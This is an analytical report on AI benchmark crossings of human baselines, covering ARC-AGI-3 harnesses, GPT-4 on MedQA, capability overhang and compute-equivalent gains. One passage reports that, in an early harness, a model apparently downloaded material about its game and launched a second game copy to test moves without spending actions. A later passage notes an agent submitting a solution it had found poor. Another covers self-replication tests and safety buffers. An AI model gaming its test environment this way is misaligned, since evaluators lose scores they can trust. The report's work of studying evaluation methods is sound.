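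Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had tried a similar method in May. GPT-5.5 scored 58.12% on the public games in his harness, above the later estimate for the average tester. When Fox and colleagues rescored his runs with a limit of 500 actions per game, the score fell to 45.1%, below that estimate. So whether GPT-5.5 had passed the average tester by May depends on the action limit.

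GPT-5.6 Sol has scores in four harnesses, all on the public games.

| Harness | What the model could draw on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning, summarized when long | 38.3% |
| Codex coding agent | Its own files, and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A tested program of the game | 96.7% |

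OpenAI ran the first two tests and Zeng and colleagues ran the others, so conditions may differ in other ways. The average ARC Prize tester scored an estimated 48%, which is between the second and third rows. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the average tester only when it could write and run code, which the testers could not do.

### ARC Prize's objection to harnesses

ARC Prize anticipated this in its paper and decided to keep specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard, because it wanted to measure how well a model handles a problem without preparation, as people do in the testing center. When someone designs a harness for these games, the score partly reflects the designer's intelligence. As an extreme example, ARC Prize published a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made.

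The paper also reports that, before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build general harnesses with access to only three public games (LS20, FT09 and VC33), then tested them on the full public set. With a harness from the Duke team that later published PRO-LONG, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a harness's success on games its designers know does not carry over to new games.

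The example only weakly supports that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had, so the harness carried over to one new game (TR87) and failed on another (BP35). BP35 is also one of the hardest public games for people. With stronger models, PRO-LONG and Schema both later did well across the public set, and Schema with Fable 5 finished every game in it, including BP35. The PRO-LONG team spent $298 on BP35 alone.

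Other parts of the objection are stronger. Anyone can study the public games while building a harness, and a model released after March 2026 may have been trained on them, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge for two of the models they tested. Rodionov found a more direct leak in an early version of his harness, which let the model run programs on a machine with internet access. In one run, the model seems to have downloaded material about the game it was playing. In another, it apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up actions. He discarded the results from those versions and closed the loopholes.

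It is less clear whether the public games are easier than the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the official harness are consistent with that, at 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But a November 2026 version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that scores are expected to be higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

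ARC Prize also points out that its testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. When it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote separate tools for each game, including maze solvers and programs that tracked moving guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools. The checklist for fair comparisons also lists tools among the conditions to match or report.

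### Replies, and two scores instead of one

OpenAI responds that no test measures a model alone. The official harness also reflects choices, such as discarding reasoning, that happened to remove something OpenAI's models had learned to rely on. OpenAI recommends that testers use the same settings as its own products.

Others argue that their harnesses are not specific to these games. Zeng and colleagues also ran Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where Astra at medium effort finished 19 of 21 public games, against 11 in a basic harness. Fox and colleagues tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a long dungeon game. Over five consecutive games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% when the log carried over between games, against 13.5% without the log. These results are good evidence that a searchable log and a tested program help in unfamiliar games generally, but they do not show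 that the same harnesses would help with other kinds of work.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for a general toolkit for building agents. The company combined the toolkit with PRO-LONG's method and reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on the official leaderboard. ARC Prize has not verified the higher score. It comes from 25 games that are not in the semi-private set, so the difference is not purely an effect of the harness.

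ARC Prize had predicted that the best general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the companies' own systems, and gave chain-of-thought prompting, which led to OpenAI's o1, as an example. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is one such idea, and after testing Astra, ARC Prize changed its policy. Its leaderboard now reports both Standard and Provider Adapter scores, labeled as such. It leaves tools such as code execution off by default and promises to declare any exceptions. Harnesses built for the games remain on a separate community leaderboard, where builders report their own scores, which ARC Prize does not usually check.

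The Provider Adapter score avoids most of ARC Prize's objections, because it was measured on hidden games without code tools or strategies written for the test. It is also the better score to compare with people's, since the people remembered their own reasoning from move to move. The Standard score remains more useful for comparing models from different companies, whose memory features differ. Neither score can be used to tell whether a company trained its model on similar games. ARC Prize regards such training as another form of overfitting, and it would tend to raise both scores.

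### Results from October and November 2026

*Memento 3* (2026) reports an agent that scored 100% on all 25 public games and took 7,518 actions in total, 44% of the human baseline of 17,135. Among the community leaderboard entries it uses for comparison, the lowest scored 20.5% and one also finished every game. A score near 100% on the public games therefore no longer distinguishes one strong harness from another.

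*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) also questions ARC Prize's early conclusion that the format of a game's input does not hold models back. Banwait had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of the game LS20, which takes people about ten actions. Given the board as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. Given a picture of the same board, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a description of the layout and the ability to write code, it needed 6. Banwait ran this test only once, on a single level, so it shows that the format can matter but not how often it does.

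Banwait also has one of the few scores for a game harness on hidden games. His system uses an open-weight model and finished 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. On the hidden games in the official competition, it scored 16.53, about 14 times the score of the first-stage winner. His public results average 59.4%, but that measure, unlike the competition's, does not give later levels more weight, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The competition also allows only nine hours on a single chip without internet access. That is far less computation than the runs that reached 99% used, which may account for part of the gap.

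## Which date to give a crossing: training, release or discovery

GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the average ARC-AGI-3 tester only after researchers gave it a way to write and run code. A chronology could date this crossing to July 2026, when OpenAI released the model, or to later that year, when the researchers reported the score. The choice makes little difference in this case, but for GPT-4 on medical exam questions, the earliest and latest defensible dates are 15 months apart.

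### Four candidate dates

Training usually ends first, and the public release follows, often months later. Someone then reports a result above a human baseline, and someone else may confirm it. The table gives these dates for ten crossings. The last column names an outside check if there was one, and otherwise the original team's own check.

| Model, and the people it passed | Training ended | Public release | First report | Check |
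|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: average rater on 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | – | By May 2022 | October 2022 | Outside team in 2023, on a later OpenAI model |
| GPT-4: top medical students on MedQA (a loose comparison) | August 2022 | March 2023 | November 2023 | Original team, on questions it had set aside |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct: most online chess players | – | September 18, 2023 | September 18, 2023 | Outside testers, later in 2023 |
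| GPT-4o: generalist doctors on journal cases | – | May 2024 | June 2025 | Original team, on the newest cases |
| Qwen2.5 after the s1 training: median AIME contestant | – | September 2024 | Early 2025 | Original team, on two other tests |
| GPT-4.5: human witnesses in a Turing test | – | February 2025 | March 2025 | Original team, with a second group of participants |
| o3: gold-medal threshold at the 2024 IOI | – | April 2025 | February 2025 | Original team, which searched the training data for the problems |
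| Gemini 2.5 Pro: gold-medal cut-off at the 2025 IMO | – | Before the contest | July 2025 | MathArena, on another 2025 contest |
| Land's system, mainly GPT-5.2: average person on ARC-AGI-2 | – | December 11, 2025 | December 15, 2025 | ARC Prize, February 3, 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: average ARC-AGI-3 tester | – | July 2026 | Later in 2026 | Original team, in two harnesses |

Developers rarely publish the date when training ended, so the table lists it only for GPT-4. The release date listed for Land's system is that of its newest model.

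GPT-4o has the longest gap between release and report, 13 months. It outscored the doctors with a short prompt and no new method, so it could have done so earlier if someone had run the test. The release date of the tested version is uncertain, though, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, and the weights may not have been those of May 2024.

The order of the dates can also vary. OpenAI reported o3's gold-level score two months before the public could use the model. The 2025 IMO problems were new in July, so backdating Gemini's crossing to its release means claiming that the model could have solved them then.

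### GPT-4 from August 2022 to November 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report on the model, dates the end of training to August 2022. OpenAI then fine-tuned an early version to follow instructions, and gave the version it launched further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. The company's announcement of March 14, 2023, which Willison quotes, describes six months of this work. According to *ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of the chatbot's uses and risks, only paying subscribers and people from a waitlist could use GPT-4 at first, and only for text.

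In November 2023, Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on MedQA from 81.4% to 90.2%, above the roughly 87% estimated for a top medical student. A chronology could therefore date this crossing to August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, to March 2023, when it was released, or to November 2023, when Medprompt was published. If the threshold is instead the exam's pass mark of about 60%, November 2023 is no longer a candidate, because GPT-4 passed with plain prompts in the month of its release.

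August 2022 is a weak choice because the usual reason for backdating is that the weights stayed the same, and these changed between August and March. The later training seems to have lowered medical scores. Nori, King and colleagues found that, without solved examples, GPT-4-base scored 90.6% on official practice questions for the exam's second step, while the released model scored 84.8%. OpenAI had found no such loss on the exams it tried.

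So the model may have had more medical ability in August than the version released to the public in March, but that ability was harder to use. OpenAI left the base model out of the main comparison in its system card because expert testers had trouble using it effectively. With simple prompts, the base model scored just below the estimated score of top students on MedQA.

March 2023 is a better choice but has a similar problem. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June, and the starting score in Microsoft's chart of Medprompt's steps is almost three points above what Nori, King and colleagues had measured in March with a comparable prompt. One possible explanation is that Microsoft used an updated model. If an update accounted for the whole difference and raised the final score by the same amount, Medprompt would have brought the March model to only about 87.4%, which is about five questions out of 1,273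 above the estimate for top students.

### A date for each question

The right date for a crossing depends on the question. The end of training, for the exact version tested, is the date to use for what the weights could do, and the release date is the one for what the public could obtain. A subscriber who had thought of Medprompt in April 2023 could have run something close to it, since it needs only the model, a set of answered questions and ordinary software.

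The date of the first report reflects what people knew, or at least what they had published. The date of confirmation is a more cautious choice, but it depends on how fast the checkers work. Land's system was two days ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 if dated by ARC Prize's announcement, but more than seven weeks ahead if dated by his submission.

A safety evaluator has to decide before the release, when nobody knows what later methods will add. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card describes tests in which more than 50 outside experts tried to draw harmful behavior out of the model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, also tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so. The report did not cover custom fine-tuning, and the testers used the methods of early 2023. Later that year, the agent program AutoGPT gave the public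 another way to use the model, though it did not overturn the center's conclusion.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", where protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one that seems dangerous today. Suppose a test measures a dangerous skill, 90% is the danger level, and later methods add as much as Medprompt added on MedQA. An evaluator who waits for 90% would approve a model that scores 81.4% with a plain prompt, and eight months later the same model would score 90.2%. With a ten-point buffer, the protections would start at 80% and cover the model from its release. Nobody can know in advance how large the buffer should be.

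Evaluators also have to consider who might find the method. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and they estimate that some enhancements cost less than 0.01% as much as training the model. For GPT-4, that would be under $5,000, which a small company or a determined individual could pay. So for safety purposes, the useful date is the earliest of the three, with an allowance for methods that do not exist yet.

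### The case for backdating

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so if a new prompt raises the model's score, the weights must already have allowed the better answers. The ability should therefore date from the model rather than the prompt. Linguists and cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction for people between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. A piano tuner who mishears a note in a noisy workshop still has a good ear, and on this view a poor prompt is like the noise.

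The comparison fails if the prompt supplies some of the skill. Medprompt supplies little of it, although its store of answered exam questions gives the model information about the task. The persona prompt in the Turing test supplied more.

The winning method may also be just the luckiest of many. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts that would each score 81.4% on an endless supply of questions. On a test of 1,273 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.1 points, and the best of 100 independent tries would land about 2.7 points too high. Medprompt gained 8.8 points, far more than luck would explain, and the result held on questions that Nori, Lee and colleagues had set aside. On a test of 30 problems, the size of the AIME set that Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1, the best of 100 prompts with a true score of 50% would reach about 73%. A crossing on so small a test should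 be confirmed on new problems before anyone dates it.

A separate objection is that a method may work in principle but take more computation than anyone would have paid for when the model came out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed computing budget. If that probability is practically zero, the task is out of reach. If it is above a chosen threshold, the model has the capability. Anything in between is too unstable to count.

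Under such a definition, the same weights can have a capability at one budget but not at another. A crossing should therefore be listed with its cost. Medprompt cost only about four cents a question on GPT-4o, but few people could have paid for the o3 preview's best score on the first ARC puzzles.

Davidson and colleagues point out that running a model once usually costs little, so the price hardly limits someone who only wants to demonstrate a capability. It matters much more to someone who wants to use the model at scale.

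The method may also need something that did not exist when the model came out, and a crossing can be dated no earlier than the newest thing the method cannot do without. Medprompt finds similar questions with an embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI released in December 2022, after GPT-4's training had ended but before its public release. Medprompt as Nori, Lee and colleagues described it therefore could not have been run in August 2022. A version without the embedding model would have scored only slightly lower, because choosing similar examples instead of random ones added only about one point. The s1 training, by contrast, could not have happened without a Gemini model newer than Qwen2.5.

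### What it takes to have a capability

These objections all raise the question of what it means for a model to be able to do something. Philosophers have discussed the same question about people since the early twentieth century. In one family of answers, someone can swim if they would swim if they tried. Philosophers have recently adapted this conditional account to AI models.

They begin with a simpler definition, in which a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. These include the prompt, the sampling method and the software around the model. This definition separates competence from performance, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. But it is too broad. If a prompt told a model to answer C to every question on a medical test, and C happened to be right every time, the model would reliably give correct answers without showing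 any medical ability.

The conditional analysis therefore requires conditions in which, across many questions, the model succeeds if it tries. Here, a model tries to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Testers can check this by changing the question. The model's answer should change if a different answer becomes correct, but stay the same if only the wording changes. In the example, the model would still answer C if a tester rewrote the question to make B correct, so its correct answers were no evidence of medical ability.

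The chess results of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct mostly pass this test. The model kept playing legal moves after Acher's random openings, so it was responding to the board, and its rating barely changed when he altered the players' names, which have no bearing on the best move. Carlini's puzzles are a partial exception, because the model's success depended on how a position was reached, which should not matter. The best explanation may be that the model continues a plausible game. That is enough to credit it with playing ordinary games at the level Acher measured, but it is weaker evidence that the model could find good moves in any position.

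Given the same kind of prompt, text-davinci-003 apparently tried to play but nearly always failed, so the analysis does not credit it with the ability on this evidence.

Qwen2.5 gives the opposite result to the instruct model. Before the s1 training, it made real attempts at the AIME problems but scored below s1, even with a vote over many answers. In the analysis, a fine-tuned model counts as a different model from the original, although very light training is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. By this standard, the crossing should be dated to s1 in early 2025 rather than to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024.

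That verdict is provisional. Under the definition, any suitable conditions count, including ones nobody has thought of, so repeated failures can't prove that a model lacks an ability. A success shows that the ability has existed as long as the weights have. The analysis therefore tends toward backdating whenever a method leaves the weights unchanged.

The date of a crossing also depends on whether it concerns a general ability or an ability in a particular setting. A cyclist with a flat tire still has the general ability to ride a bicycle but can't ride that one today. Similarly, GPT-4 may have had a general ability to play better chess than users could get from it in its chat-only format. A crossing in general ability dates from the end of training, while one in a particular setting dates from the release. Ability in a setting depends on which conditions users were able to change.

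*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A model has a capability only if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, and small changes of wording do not destroy it. Capabilities that prompting can bring out count as latent, and those that require training count as absent. GPT-4's medical skill does not depend on one exact prompt, since its score rose step by step as the researchers added techniques. But its average would depend on which prompts are in the range. It would fall below the estimate for top students with the prompts that most people wrote in March 2023, and rise above it with careful prompts. The date of the crossing would therefore still depend on which prompts are counted.

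### An interval in place of a single date

A more informative record would give the interval from the release of the newest model the method needs to the first report of the result. It would also state the method, its cost and whether anyone outside the team had confirmed the result. Backdating the crossing to the model's release would require that someone had already published the method by then and that the method added no knowledge specific to the task.

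| Crossing | Interval | Method and cost | Backdate to the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, chess | September 18, 2023 | A game record to continue, one run per move | Yes, though the date is the same |
| GPT-4o, diagnosis | May 2024 to June 2025 | A short prompt, and $2,745 of medical tests per case | Yes |
| InstructGPT, BIG-Bench Hard | By May to October 2022 | Three worked examples for each task, one run per question | No, because researchers wrote the examples for each task |
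| GPT-4, MedQA | March to November 2023 | Medprompt, five runs per question after preparation | No, because the combination was new and used answered exam questions |
| Land's system, ARC-AGI-2 | December 11 to 15, 2025 | Up to 29 answers and three judges, $38.99 per task | No, because Land built it for these puzzles |

The rule is probably too strict with InstructGPT. Codex's results with nonsensical examples suggest that the worked examples gave the models very little information about how to solve the problems, so the ability was most likely present at release. Knowledge of a task is a matter of degree, but the rule treats it as a yes-or-no question.

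"Already published" has the same weakness. Most of Medprompt's parts, including chain-of-thought prompting and voting, were in use before GPT-4's release in March 2023. If only the parts must have been published, GPT-4 meets the first condition. If the full method must have been published, hardly any newly discovered method will qualify, and the rule will exclude the abilities that took longest to discover.

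This makes the rule unsuitable for safety decisions. It requires evidence that a model had an ability, which is reasonable for a historical record. But an evaluator who applied it before a release would count only the abilities that published methods could already show, which is the mistake a safety buffer is meant to prevent.

The interval can also start too late. OpenAI's outside experts had access to versions of GPT-4 starting in August 2022, and o3's gold-level score existed before its release. A company may use a model internally for months without any public record. The interval's end depends on publication, so a method that a team finds and keeps private is not recorded either.

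Each cost needs its own date because the price of running a given model tends to fall. A method that nobody could afford at release may be cheap a year later with the same weights. An entry that gives only the price at the first report would make the crossing look more or less practical than it was for most of the interval.

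## Unused ability and the measured speed of progress

A model's ability to reach a human level goes unused from the model's release until the first report of that result. The amount of unused ability in current models is hard to estimate. These delays also affect a figure forecasters rely on, the time AI systems take to get from one human level to the next.

### Two meanings of capability overhang

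Writers use *capability overhang* to mean either ability that a released model has but nobody has yet drawn out, or ability that people know about but mostly do not use. GPT-4's ability to score 90.2% on MedQA was the first kind until Microsoft published Medprompt in November 2023. It then became the second kind, because the method was public but most people still typed plain questions.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report aimed at governments, defines capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. The company measured how much reasoning text its models produced for subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan. The models produced seven times as much for a user at the 95th percentile as for the median user, and 15 times as much for the average OpenAI employee. Among paying business users who were active each month, 19% had never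 used data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

These figures measure how much work the model did, not what people gained from it, and OpenAI profits when people use its models more. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks talk of such a gap lets the company avoid admitting that its product lacks a clear market.

Better training and habits could close the gap between what models are known to be able to do and what people use them for. Undiscovered ability is harder to deal with because nobody knows where it is or how large it is.

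### Why a measured gain is only a lower bound

Researchers can measure what a method adds only after someone has found the method. For a given model and test,

undiscovered ability = best possible score − score with the usual method

measured gain = best score anyone has reached − score with the usual method

The measured gain from a better method is a lower bound on a model's unused ability, because the best possible score is at least as high as the best score so far. On MedQA, GPT-4's unused ability in March 2023 was therefore at least about 8.8 points, provided that its weights stayed the same and Medprompt did not supply the skill. Failing to find a better method does not show that a model has no unused ability.

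Unused ability matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Davidson and colleagues advise testers to use the best methods available and to treat the result as a minimum. Their safety buffer allows for later gains.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had a buffer of this kind. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of its attempts, and it counted a danger threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. At a 10% success rate, a person who can recognize a correct result has about a 90% chance of getting one within 22 attempts. A harness that checks the model's work could run and check these attempts automatically.

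Davidson and colleagues add that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how people use a model and can restrict it when a dangerous method appears. That works only while the model runs on the developer's computers, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public.

### Measuring a method by the training it replaces

A gain of 10 points on a math test and a gain of 10 points on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert gains into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and a new method raises its score to p*. If a model would need training compute C′ to score p* without the method, then

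compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that the method helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

Few developers train a series of models just to find C′, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for cases where a small model using the method beat a larger one without it. On the GSM8K math problems, PaLM 62B with chain-of-thought prompting outscored PaLM 540B without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took roughly nine times as much compute (540 ÷ 62), which puts the gain at about 9.

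To express this as time, divide the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of the yearly growth in compute. If the compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, a gain of 9 is worth

ln 9 ÷ ln 5 = 2.20 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 1.4 years

On that assumption, the prompt raised the GSM8K score by as much as about 1.4 years of model progress would have. The table applies the same conversion to other 2023 estimates.

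| Method | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Time at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | Above 26 | Above 2 years |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Questions on everyday physics | About 2 | 5 months |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K | About 9 | 1.4 years |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Facts, math and dates | Above 20 | Above 1.9 years |
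| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Translation | 1 (no gain) | None |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | GSM8K | Above 26 | Above 2 years |
| AlphaCode's selection of programs | Programming contests | About 6 | 1.1 years |
| Agent program that tests and revises code | HumanEval | Above 10 | Above 1.4 years |

Most methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks.

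### How far to trust the conversion

The figures come from papers that introduced the methods, whose authors had reason to choose tests on which their method did well.

The lower bounds depend on which models existed. The number 26 appears twice in the table because both comparisons used the same two GPT-3 sizes, about 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each method beat the largest model available for comparison, so the two methods' true gains may differ a great deal.

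Davidson and colleagues point out that Google also gave PaLM 540B too little training text for its size. A better-trained model of that size would have scored higher, so the prompt would have replaced less compute. The researchers made a second estimate from newer Anthropic models, whose training they expected to be better balanced. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight question sets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no usable answer. If compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 1.2 to 2 equals about six weeks to five months of growth, far less than 1.4 years. The newer sets contained less math, which may explain part of the difference.

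A huge gain can also mean that extra training does little to raise the test score. One extrapolation put the gain from Google's fine-tuning of PaLM on scientific text, combined with voting, at 1.2 million-fold on a set of contest math problems. That would be worth almost nine years of progress. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. The measure fails when the plain model cannot do the task, which is common with harnesses for long tasks.

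The gains from several methods cannot simply be multiplied. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining methods on one task, but they found too little data to measure the effect.

The growth rate is another weak point, because "fivefold growth" does not describe the leading models in every year. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into further training of a smaller model, as an article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains.

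Developers also find ways to get more from the same compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, calls the product of training compute and this gain in efficiency "effective compute". Its best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute then grows 50-fold a year, and a ninefold gain equals about seven months of growth. The range from 2 to 50 gives five months to almost a year. Some of the efficiency gain comes from training models to reason, so this calculation may count part of the improvement twice.

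The conversion is most useful for judging whether a method is worth weeks, months or years of progress. For chain-of-thought prompting, the 1.4-year figure from GSM8K is near the top of what the evidence supports on most tests.

### Reasoning models in the same unit

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the measure to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was probably built from GPT-4o. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of earlier OpenAI models against their training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute would be needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100.

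The extra training most likely added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original model. At fivefold growth per year, a tenfold gain is again equivalent to about 1.4 years of growth.

Reasoning training is too substantial to count as elicitation, but part of its benefit comes from letting the model think for longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of roughly three. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the benefit credited to training probably came from longer answers.

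Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection. Their advantage was largest in mathematics, where software can check an answer, and slight in guessing where a photograph was taken and in writing fiction.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has collected dates for how long programs took to cross the human range in several activities.

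| Activity | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Chess | Beginner | Best player | About 50 years |

The Go dates show how much judgment these figures involve. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs already played better than beginners in 1987, but early programs did not enter tournaments and had no ratings, so the date they reached beginner level is unknown. For the top of the human range, she used DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. Three games do not prove that a program is stronger overall, but in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against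 the one that had beaten him. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

The times for the four activities range from 3 years to about 50, so there is no typical figure to apply to a new test. The ImageNet range is also much narrower than the others.

Developers built or trained the ImageNet, Go and chess programs for a single activity, so the best way to use each one was largely known from the start. People look for the best ways to use a general language model after its release, so its score on a given test can rise before the next model comes out.

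### How a late discovery changes the record

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months. The first scores 30 on some test, and each later model scores 10 points more than the last. The average person scores 55 and the best person 75. Some prompt would add 20 points to every model's score.

| When someone finds the prompt | AI passes the average person | AI passes the best person | Time between |
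|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Before the first release | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Month 20 | Month 18 | Month 20 | 2 months |

The models improve at the same rate in all three histories. In the record where the prompt is found at month 20, AI crosses the whole human range in two months and passes the best person two months later than the models could have. A forecaster who saw only that record would conclude that progress had been six times as fast as it was.

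The MedQA scores show the same problem in real data. The exam's pass mark is about 60%, and a rough estimate for a top student is 87%. Answering in one run without solved examples, OpenAI's models exceeded the pass mark with GPT-4 in March 2023 and the student estimate with o1-preview in September 2024, 18 months later. When researchers could use any method, Flan-PaLM exceeded the pass mark with voting in December 2022, and GPT-4 exceeded the student estimate with Medprompt in November 2023, 11 months later. If GPT-4's result is dated to the model's release in March 2023, the gap shrinks to three months.

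On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between a fixed method and the best one is larger.

| Model | ARC Prize's basic harness, hidden games | Best result in another harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 58.1%, public games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 96.7%, public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9%, hidden games |

In the basic harness, scores stayed near zero until July 2026 and jumped above the average tester's estimated 48% in September. With the best harnesses, GPT-5.5 had passed that level by May, although it falls just short under a stricter limit on moves. Measured only with the basic harness, models therefore reached that level about four months later, and their progress looked sudden.

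The two columns are not directly comparable, because the 58.1%, the 96.7% and the estimate for the average tester all come from the public games. The difference in games probably explains only a small part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets of games differed by less than 6 points in the basic harness, while changing the harness added more than 80 points.

### Where the harness made little difference

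METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found no such effect on software tasks. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Some software engineers doubted its results because it ran models in its own harnesses instead of the commercial ones that programmers use.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two models' results in METR's own agent software, ReAct and Triframe, with their results in Claude Code or Codex. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model advises, several propose actions and others rate them. Claude Code and Codex have longer instructions, including to-do lists, and their developers tuned them for their own models.

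| Model | METR's harness | Commercial harness | How often the commercial harness came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from a bootstrap, which recalculates both horizons on many random samples of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, each harness did better in about half of the samples. Codex did worse than Triframe in most samples, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

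The commercial harnesses may not have helped because programmers usually check on these tools as they work, and nobody does that in METR's tests. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was there. In one run in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

The comparison is limited because METR tested the general GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex, and because the software connecting the commercial harnesses to the tests was still rough. However, the researcher doubted that the Codex version would more than double the time horizon, and METR's earlier trials with other models had also found no major improvement.

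In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness for Alibaba's models, on the same 50 software tasks with the same model to see how much a harness improves as its developers work on it. The share of tasks solved did not rise significantly. Some early versions solved more tasks than later ones, and the later versions used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a small improvement, but they would probably have revealed one as large as those on ARC-AGI-3.

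The limits of the simpler harness may explain the contrast. ARC Prize's basic harness discarded the model's reasoning between moves and did not let it run code, so a better harness could provide something essential. METR's harnesses already let a model act, see the results and continue, so the commercial ones had less to add. But the effect is not always small on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code.

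### What the speed of crossing measures

If crossing speed tracks underlying progress, faster crossings mean that the models themselves are improving faster. The best support for this comes from measurements that do not depend on one test. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the leading score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when reasoning models arrived. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply even in ARC Prize's fixed harness, so better harnesses cannot explain the whole rise.

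This reading works better over decades than over months. If a method typically gives the same gain as a few weeks to two years of growth in compute, discovering it hardly affects a crossing that took 30 or 50 years. But it could account for much of a three-year interval like the one on ImageNet, and all of an 11-month interval like the one on MedQA.

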